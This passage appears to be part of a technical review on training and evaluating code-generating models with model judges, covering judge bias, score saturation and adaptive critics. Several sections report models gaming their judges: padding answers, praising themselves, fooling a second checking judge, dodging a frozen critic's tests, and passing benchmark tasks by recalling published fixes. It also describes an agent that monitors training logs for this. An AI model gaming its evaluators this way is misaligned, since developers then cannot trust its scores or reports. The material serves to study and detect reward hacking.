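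Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained with either a weak or a strong judge. In a test before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of the medical criteria and 19.8 per cent of the science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly accepted 4.8 and 5.5 per cent. An acceptance counted as wrong if it contradicted the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training.

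To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is

E = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits).

If the training judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, E is 65 per cent. With the weak judge, E rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. So even the strong judge, which made few mistakes at the start, gave a fair amount of its new credit wrongly.

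These rates cover only new credits, and a criterion that the judge marks inconsistently can count as new several times, so they don't show that most of the credited criteria were wrong. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, provides better evidence of harm. The model trained on the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end.

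The training judges made three kinds of mistakes in similar numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, such as giving one of two required facts. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions used to group the mistakes, so the grouping depends partly on how one model interpreted them.

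Even with a better judge, training improved answers by the rubric's standards but made them worse in other respects. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare medical answers from before and after training on a strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

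The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria that rewarded presence. The evidence is correlational, and each set-up had only one training run, so the study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. But the panel rated the longer answers worse when it had no rubric, so a general preference for length can't easily explain the result. The static web judges also had long checklists, which may have encouraged padding as much as any preference for long code did.

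The same rise and fall appears in an experiment with different models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently mark the answers every 20 steps. On science questions, the largest model's independent score fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps, while the training judge's score kept rising.

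One remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same easy criteria. All attempts at the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. With about half the criteria dropped, the fall was 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The method adds almost no overhead, but it only slows the exploitation and doesn't stop it.

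A second model judge may not catch reward hacking that the first one misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which judges that reason before scoring did not prevent hacking. The model trained on them also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check the result. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence of quality if the same outputs can fool both.

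### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias to a judge. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

J_biased = J_clean + α · b,

where J_clean is an ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus. This is the length example in a general form. The researchers can track the clean score and the bonus separately during training.

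Qwen3-4B was trained on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering healthcare questions, with one of four planted biases in each run. The table shows the step at which exploitation began, defined as the point where the bonus had visibly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Healthcare |
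|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A particular layout | 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

In the six runs with exploitation, the rewarded score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Models from all six also did worse on a benchmark for their own type of task than a model trained without the planted bias. On the instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained without the bias scored 33.3, but the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On a general benchmark scored by another model judge, the self-praising model did better than the one trained without the bias, 10.5 to 8.5, perhaps because that judge also rewarded some of the same habits.

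Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. Particular words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary training did not suppress them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so rewarding quality initially discouraged it. The pattern holds within both kinds of task, but it is suggestive at best because each had only three exploited biases.

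The bonus was also large. In the main runs α was 0.5, and the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. This suggests that clean scores run from 0 to 1, in which case the bonus equals 5 points on a ten-point scale. Few real biases are likely to be that strong. The onsets came in the same order at other values of α from 0.3 to 1.0, but even 0.3 would equal 3 points on that scale.

The model might have exploited the other biases with more training. Exploitation of self-praise appeared between steps 400 and 480 in both kinds of task, so a run that stopped at step 400 would not have shown it. Finding no exploitation in a short training run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

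Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of exploitation, without access to the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a guess about what has changed and tests it. The best version's estimate of when exploitation started was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from one run. A simpler monitor that judged each step on its own missed three of the six cases. Changes in style are easier to detect by comparing answers over time, and the same comparison would be possible with repositories. These figures come only from runs that contained exploitation, so they don't measure false alarms.

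### How far this applies to repositories

These experiments cover web pages, instruction following, and answers to medical and science questions, but none trains a generator to write software libraries. The Qwen team used its repository evaluator to filter training data and reports no reinforcement learning against it. A brief search found no study that trained a generator by reinforcement learning on an agent's scores for whole repositories, though one may exist. *From Repositories to Training Environments* covers the same kind of task, but its verifier is a test suite.

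Cost may partly explain the gap. Suppose each training step uses 64 specifications with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 repositories. A run of 400 steps would need 409,600 evaluations. PRDJudge, the evaluator of Python projects described earlier, takes about 45 minutes per repository, so the run would take about 35 years of machine time. Developers can run evaluations in parallel, but they would still have to pay for them. Reaching even the earliest onset in CHERRL, at step 68, would take about 70,000 evaluations.

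The general mechanism should apply to repositories, because it needs only a judge with a consistent bias and attempts that differ in the feature the judge favours. It is much less certain how fast exploitation would develop or how much harm it would do. An evaluator that installs and runs a library has evidence that a judge of medical answers lacks, and a crash is hard to disguise with confident prose. But a repository contains far more material than an answer, and an evaluator can test only part of it, so the generator has more places to gain undeserved credit.

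Hidden tests would also make exploitation easier to detect in code than in written answers. If the evaluation score kept rising while the unit-test score fell, developers would have evidence of exploitation that didn't depend on another model judge. They would still need to read some of the cases where the scores disagree, since the tests can be wrong too.

### Biases a repository evaluator might have

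No experiment has measured how models learn to exploit a repository evaluator during training, so what follows is inferred from the other domains and from the evaluator errors described earlier.

The model seems most likely to learn a preference for quantity. A checklist drawn from a specification mostly lists things the software should do, just as the medical rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain. It rarely has items such as "has no unnecessary dependencies" or "contains no unused code". Training could therefore produce larger repositories, with more options and longer documentation, that pass the checklist but are harder to maintain. Items that penalise bloat would help, but no checklist can cover every way to make a project worse.

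Compound requirements are another likely weakness. If an item asks the duration library to read and write durations in every unit, an evaluator might test only reading in hours and pass the whole item. A generator trained on these verdicts would be rewarded without implementing the rest. Splitting the item into separate requirements should reduce this error, but it would lengthen the checklist and require more tests.

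An evaluator that runs code may favor code that passes the tests it usually runs. If it always tests the example from the specification and a few simple inputs, training rewards code that handles those inputs and gives no credit for handling unusual ones. Varying the tests between training steps would reduce the reward for handling only the usual inputs, provided that all attempts in a group face equally hard tests.

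The evaluator may also favour code from its own model family. On judges' preferences, Wang and colleagues cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The same preference may not extend to whole repositories. If it does, its effect depends on the training method. In GRPO, one generator writes every attempt in a group, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. But if some attempts look more like the evaluator's own code than others, training would push the generator towards that style.

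Adding the same bonus to every repository's score still changes which ones pass a fixed cutoff. If an evaluator adds one point to everything from its own model family, repositories that deserve a 7 pass a cutoff of 8. The Qwen team's filter could have this problem because the same in-house model wrote and evaluated the repositories, but the paper doesn't test for it. One possible test is to have evaluators from several families score the same repositories, then check whether each gives its own family higher scores than the hidden tests and the other evaluators would predict.

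Using the same model to write and evaluate code also risks shared misunderstandings. If the model misreads "1h 30m" when it writes the library, it may misread it the same way when it writes the evaluator's tests. The library would then pass even if the evaluator had no preference for its own code. A test that takes its expected value directly from the specification would catch the error, and an evaluator from another model family might catch it too.

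## When scores stop separating good repositories from bad

Saturation can make scores useless even if the evaluator makes no obvious mistakes and the generator takes no shortcuts. Developers run into it when training models and when comparing them.

### Ceilings, floors and compression

Nearly all scores are high at a ceiling and low at a floor. Compression means that repositories of clearly different quality get scores in the same narrow band, which can lie anywhere on the scale. For example, an evaluator might give a 6 both to a duration library that passes half its hidden tests and to one that passes 90 per cent.

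When nearly every repository scores near the top, the repositories may all be good, in which case developers need harder specifications. The evaluator may also be missing the remaining faults, in which case they need a better evaluator. If repositories that all received a 9 still vary widely in their scores on hidden unit tests, the evaluator is probably missing something. In SpecBench, programs with near-maximum scores on the visible tests did very differently on the hidden ones. When nearly every repository scores near the bottom, the generator may be too weak for the task, or the evaluator may treat every blemish as a failure.

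With an all-or-nothing reward, ceilings and floors are equally bad for training. Suppose a generator makes n independent attempts at a task and each passes with probability p. The chance that all n get the same reward is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, this is under 1 per cent when p is 0.5, but 43 per cent when p is either 0.9 or 0.1.

When only full marks earn a reward, attempts at whole repositories often earn nothing. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, Qwen3.8-Max earned full marks in 23.0 per cent of attempts at the fifth of training tasks with the smallest scope, a measure that combines lines of code and outside dependencies, and in 13.4 per cent at the fifth with the largest. At 13.4 per cent, about 32 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the share would be higher if some tasks were much harder than others. The paper's tests give partial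 credit, which avoids much of this problem.

### How equal scores stall training

The group-relative advantage, (score − group mean) / group standard deviation, shows what happens to the training signal as scores converge.

| Scores of four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 4 | 6.75 | 1.92 | 1.17, 0.65, −0.39, −1.43 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | No signal |
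| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | No signal |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the first group, training encourages the two better attempts and discourages the two worse ones, roughly in proportion to the differences in their scores. When all the scores are equal, whether they are all 9 or all 2, every attempt is at the mean, so training doesn't encourage or discourage any of them.

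The last group is more dangerous than a tie because one extra point, which the evaluator might not give again on a second run, produces a larger advantage than the 9 received in the first group. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. Unless all the scores are equal, the squared advantages add up to the number of attempts, here four, however small the spread.

If the extra point is pure luck, it goes to an attempt other than the best one three times in four. Score compression also makes a biased evaluator easier to exploit. A one-point bias rarely changes which attempt wins when good work scores three points higher than bad work, but it determines the winner when every attempt would otherwise get an 8.

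Developers could score groups with close scores several times or leave them out of training. They could also skip dividing by the standard deviation, which would reduce the push on the lucky attempt from 1.73 to 0.75 and raise the push on the 9 in the first group to 2.25. Allowing half marks would help only if the evaluator can reliably tell an 8 from an 8.5.

### Different quality, same result

A pass-or-fail test has only two possible results. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-RM* that, on repair tasks, such tests can't separate two successful attempts or two unsuccessful ones. In an example from *The Verification Horizon*, one bug fix removes the root cause and another only hides the symptom. Both can pass every test, though a maintainer would much prefer the first.

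In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR reports that maintainers would not have merged many patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had accepted. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review the patches and decide whether they would merge them. These three projects account for only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and maintainers can reject a working patch for style or project policy. But style and policy are part of quality too, and a generator rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to attend to them.

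An evaluator's ten-point scale should separate these cases better than a pass mark can. As generators improve, it matters most how well the scale separates repositories near the top.

### Raising the cutoff

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs an evaluator that can identify good repositories, even if it can't rank them exactly. The Qwen team tested this by pooling the repositories from its NL2Repo-Bench comparison and averaging the unit-test scores of those above each cutoff. The table gives the results for the fourth version of the evaluator's instructions, with the number of repositories in brackets.

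| Evaluation score | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.572 (198) | 0.550 (220) | 0.535 (225) | 0.548 (212) |
| 8 or more | 0.615 (139) | 0.595 (129) | 0.610 (133) | 0.611 (118) |
| 9 or more | 0.652 (81) | 0.683 (52) | 0.640 (65) | 0.671 (61) |
| 10 | 0.721 (30) | 0.795 (19) | 0.753 (20) | 0.719 (18) |

With Opus 4.7, raising the cutoff from 8 to 10 lifts the average unit-test score from 0.615 to 0.721 but leaves only 30 of the 139 repositories. The stricter cutoff suits a developer who can generate many more candidates, because losing good ones matters less than keeping bad ones out. With few candidates per task, it may leave too little to train on.

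Based on the counts, repositories scoring from 7 up to 8 with Opus 4.7 pass 47 per cent of their tests on average, compared with 56 per cent for those from 8 up to 9, 61 per cent for those from 9 up to 10, and 72 per cent for those with a 10. So the scores were not saturated on these repositories, and even the top scores carried some information. However, the figures pool all the tasks, so part of the rise may come from easy specifications.

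But a 10 does not guarantee quality. Repositories rated 10 by Opus 4.7 fail more than a quarter of their tests on average, as do those rated 10 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, while those rated 10 by Qwen 3.7 Plus fail about a fifth. Over-strict tests may account for some of these failures. Even so, the top score appears to go to repositories that could still be much better. A library that passes 72 per cent of its tests can get a 10, which leaves the evaluator no higher score for one that passes them all.

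### Why the best ranker may not be the best filter

An evaluator can perfectly rank repositories written for the same specification and still fail to separate good from bad when it applies one fixed cutoff to repositories across all specifications.

| Repository | Unit-test score | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, first library | 0.90 | 7 | 8 |
| Easy task, second library | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
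| Hard task, first library | 0.40 | 9 | 3 |
| Hard task, second library | 0.30 | 8 | 4 |

Evaluator A ranks both pairs correctly but scores the hard task too high and the easy one too low. A cutoff of 8 on its scores keeps the two worst libraries, which have an average unit-test score of 0.35. Evaluator B ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but the same cutoff keeps libraries that average 0.85. A would be the better choice for reinforcement learning, which compares attempts at the same task.

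The Qwen team sees this conflict in its own results. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranks repositories much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but at a cutoff of 8 its average unit-test score is 0.595, compared with DeepSeek's 0.611. That difference of 0.016 is too small to establish a conflict. If unit-test scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the standard error of a difference between samples of this size is nearly 0.04. At cutoffs of 9 and 10, Qwen 3.7 Plus also has the higher average.

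There is better evidence that a model can be good at choosing the best candidate but bad at rewarding all of them. Shum and colleagues compared two models trained to read a coding agent's full record of work and estimate the probability that its patch was correct. Picking patches by their scores improved results on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 points with the first model and 4.5 with the second. But when the scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning, training with the first model steadily improved the generator, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

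The two models differed in how well they separated good attempts from bad ones overall. The first had an ROC-AUC of 0.764 and the second 0.669. They also differed in calibration, which is how closely a stated probability matches the real success rate. Expected calibration error sorts the attempts into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in group b − average score in group b|,

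where n_b is the number of attempts in group b and N is the total. If patches with scores around 0.9 are correct only 60 per cent of the time, their group contributes an error of 0.3, weighted by its size. The first model's ECE was 0.077 and the second's was 0.210.

Comparing one pair of models can't show whether separation or calibration made the difference. Separation should matter more for reinforcement learning, because an error shared by every attempt at a task cancels out. That error doesn't cancel out when scores are compared with a fixed cutoff, so calibration should matter more there. In either case, best-of-N accuracy is not enough to choose an evaluator for training.

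Shum and colleagues also found that scoring models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse picks when given more candidates. Each extra candidate is another chance for a bad patch to get a score that is far too high, and one such error is enough to make the model pick the wrong patch. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to 0.067 with 100,000.

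### Does filtering produce a better generator?

*The Verification Horizon* directly tests whether evaluator scores can filter training data. The Qwen team wrote specifications from public GitHub repositories and had a strong in-house model build a repository from each. Simple rules removed empty, malformed and timed-out attempts, leaving 19,050. The same model then scored these, and the team kept those that scored 8 or higher. The paper's text gives the number kept as 9,294, but its results table lists 9,139.

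The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on three versions of this data and tested it, apparently on NL2Repo-Bench, with the network disabled. Each figure is an average of three runs. Training on the two smaller data sets ended at step 426, so their last results appear in the 450-step column.

| Training data | Size | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
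| Evaluator score of 8 or more | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The model scored 11.41 before training. Training on a random selection of the stronger model's work raised this to 21.61, and training on the same amount of filtered data raised it to 23.52. About 84 per cent of the total gain therefore required no filtering, and filtering added the remaining 1.91 points.

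The paper treats the 1.91-point difference as confirmation that the evaluator's scores are useful for choosing data. The difference is some evidence of that, but the paper gives no error bars, and a single model's results vary by at least as much during training. The model trained on all the data lost 1.99 points between steps 300 and 450, then gained 3.60 by step 600. The filtered data was also slightly worse than the random selection at step 150. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random selections would show how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the evaluator.

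Training on everything gave the best result, 24.75, though it took 600 steps instead of 426. The Qwen team concludes that the evaluator is most valuable when the candidate pool is small. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because it limited the training data, not the number of candidates. The team generated and evaluated all 19,050 attempts, so filtering saved only fine-tuning steps, which probably take little compute compared with building and inspecting thousands of repositories. The result for the full data set suggests that a developer with a small pool might do better to keep everything.

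The same model also generated and evaluated the data, so the filter may have missed mistakes that the model makes in both roles. The model gave about 48 per cent of its own attempts a score of 8 or more. Selecting the same number of attempts by unit-test score, where the original projects' tests still apply, would show how much a better filter could help.

### A benchmark at its ceiling

SWE-bench Verified illustrates a score ceiling on a public leaderboard. Vals AI, an evaluation company, tests nearly every model with the same simple agent framework for its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026. These are the top seven results.

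| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 96.4 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 1.15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4 | 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 2.05 |

Only 2 points, or 10 of the 500 tasks, separate first place from seventh. If the tasks are a sample of the repairs that users care about, a score of 96 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so most of this order could be due to chance. The models now differ far more in cost than in accuracy, and Opus 5 costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it.

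The harder tasks distinguished between the models for longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led NL2Repo-Bench in December 2025, solves 83 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes but only 31 per cent of those that would take one to four hours. Opus 5 solves 90 per cent of the longer tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solves all of them. That group has only 42 tasks, so the two models differ by about four tasks, and Opus 5 ranks higher overall.

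Models with nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified can score far apart on other benchmarks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 5 at 96.0. On NL2Repo-Bench they score 56.8 and 75.3, and on SWE-bench Pro 64.6 and 79.2. The origin of the NL2Repo-Bench figures is uncertain, so the exact gap is unreliable, but it is much too large to be consistent with the two models being equally capable.

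The benchmark's faulty tests also make scores this high suspicious. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, probably in part by recalling the published fixes. OpenAI cited both the faulty tests and this kind of contamination when it dropped the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it.

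When scores reach a ceiling, evaluators usually switch to harder tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announces such a switch for the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) dashboard of AI capabilities. But a new benchmark has its own faults, as OpenAI showed when it later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and models' scores on it soon begin to climb too.

### Should the evaluator improve with the generator?

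A developer can also keep the task and improve the evaluator. *The Verification Horizon* argues that an evaluator calibrated on weak generators may not distinguish between high-quality repositories, so developers should update it periodically as the generator improves. The paper compares this to adversarial training, in which one model learns to produce convincing examples while another learns to detect them.

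An accompanying graph shows the generator improving until it outpaces the evaluator, then stalling or exploiting it, and improving again after each evaluator update. The curve is schematic and doesn't plot measurements. The paper doesn't report a training run in which the team updated its repository evaluator this way.

The reasoning is sound but limited, and newer scores make the concern more pressing. The repositories in the Qwen team's validation set came from models released by about April 2026. Those that Opus 4.7 rated 10 passed 72 per cent of their tests on average. Opus 5 reportedly averages 75.3 per cent on NL2Repo-Bench across all its repositories, good and bad. If Opus 4.7 rated Opus 5's repositories by the same standard, it might well give a large share of them a 9 or 10, and its scores could no longer guide further improvement. Nobody has published a test of this, which would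 require collecting repositories from current generators and checking whether the evaluator can still rank the ones that pass, say, 80 to 100 per cent of their tests.

### A critic that learns

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator and a generator together, though on short programs and biographies instead of repositories. The evaluator, called the critic, is a language model that reads an output and proposes one requirement the output probably fails. For the duration library, it might propose that "1h30m", with no space, should give 5,400. A separate validator then checks whether the library meets that requirement. The critic earns the reward if the library fails, and the generator earns it if the library passes.

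The method rests on a simple equivalence. An output meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so checking the worst case can replace checking them all. The training objective is

max over π_g, min over π_c, of E[R(s, a, c)],

where π_g is the generator, π_c is the critic, s is the instruction, a is the generator's output and c is the requirement the critic picks. R is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The generator tries to raise the average and the critic tries to lower it. In practice the critic doesn't always find the worst case, so a pass shows only that the output survived one challenge.

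Wu and colleagues tested the method on five families of programming benchmarks, starting from two versions of a small Qwen coding model. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed test suites | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Learning critic | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The learning critic gained only 0.9 and 0.7 points over fixed test suites, but it used 192,000 test executions instead of 7.86 million, and 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000. Running fewer tests could matter more for repositories, where each check is much slower.

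In the experiment most relevant to saturation, Wu and colleagues froze the critic while the generator kept learning. Within three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 per cent to 33.9 per cent, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39 per cent. They found that the frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, which the generator had learned to avoid without really fixing its code.

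Some fall in the detection rate is expected when training succeeds, because a better generator makes fewer errors. But the learning critic found more errors than the frozen critic, even though its generator was, if anything, slightly better. Training with the learning critic raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, from 91.5 to 93.3 per cent, compared with 92.1 for the frozen critic. The two final scores differ by only two problems, so the detection rates are stronger evidence.

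The loss of signal is clearer in the biography experiment. The generator soon survived about 81 per cent of challenges from a frozen critic, but only about 60 per cent from a learning critic, even late in training. A pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.15 at 81 per cent and 0.24 at 60 per cent, close to the maximum of 0.25. By adapting, the critic kept the rewards varied enough for the generator to learn from.

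However, the generator trained with the frozen critic scored slightly higher on the main measure, the share of stated facts that were correct, at 0.825 against 0.817 for the generator trained with the learning critic. It had learned to state less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the other generator gave 21.6. Wu and colleagues reasonably regard the frozen critic's result as superficial, but a reader who cares most about avoiding errors might disagree, since that generator's biographies also contained fewer false statements.

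### What has to stay fixed

RLAC updates its critic throughout training but checks the critic's claims with a fixed validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. A critic can only improve if something other than the critic and the generator determines when it is right.

Repositories built from a specification often lack such a validator. A critic rewarded for finding failures would have an incentive to invent requirements that are not in the specification. When the specification comes from an existing library, developers can run the critic's test on the original library and discard the test if the original fails. This would filter out requirements that the original doesn't meet, but not requirements based on arbitrary details of how it works. For a new specification with no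 original, a person or another model would have to judge whether each test is fair.

Changing the evaluator also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a developer updates both the generator and the evaluator, and scores all four combinations of old and new versions on the same specifications.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| New generator | 8.8 | 7.4 |

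A developer who scored each generator only with the evaluator in use at the time would see a fall from 8.6 to 7.4 and might conclude that training had failed. Under the new evaluator, the generator improved by 1.3 points, most of which the old evaluator missed because it was already giving scores close to its maximum. Any evaluator update therefore needs to include scoring the old generator again with the new evaluator.

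Public benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the research organisation's agent framework, test environments and token limits. Scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and now plots only results from the new version by default. This keeps the graph consistent but leaves out older models that were not re-evaluated.

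*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Readers could then see whether a model still leads after faulty tasks are removed. An evaluator's developers could similarly publish scores under both its old and new versions for at least one generation of models.

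Updating the evaluator disrupts a fixed score cutoff more than it disrupts reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group, so the evaluator can change between groups as long as the same version scores every attempt in a group. With a fixed cutoff, developers would need to choose the cutoff again after each update by checking which repositories it keeps, because an 8 from a stricter evaluator may represent much better work than an 8 from the old one.

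Scoring the original library and an empty folder would catch the worst miscalibration in an updated evaluator. The library should score near the top of the scale and the empty folder at the bottom. *From Repositories to Training Environments* uses the same check for training tasks, accepting a task only if the original project gets full marks from the tests and an untouched workspace gets zero. These two scores wouldn't show whether the evaluator can separate two good repositories, so the reference set would also need libraries with known, minor faults, such as one that handles everything except weeks.

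That paper also tries the other remedy for a ceiling, making the tasks harder while leaving the generator out of the process. An agent revises each project, its specification and its tests to increase

Q = A · C · S.

Here A is 1 if the task passes the two reference checks and 0 otherwise, C measures how many of the project's functions depend on one another, and S measures the project's scope. Computing Q requires running the tests and analysing the code, but doesn't require a model to attempt the task. A model trained on the revised tasks scored 46.4 per cent on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 41.3 per cent for one trained without the revisions. The revisions also repaired broken tasks, which may account for some of the gain.

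Harder tasks can spread the scores out again without any change to the evaluator, but they don't make the evaluator better at noticing faults. If it already gives a 10 to libraries that fail a quarter of their tests, it will have more chances to miss such faults in larger projects. So a developer who makes the tasks harder still needs a fixed set of repositories, with quality checked by people and by tests, that neither the generator nor the evaluator ever trains on.
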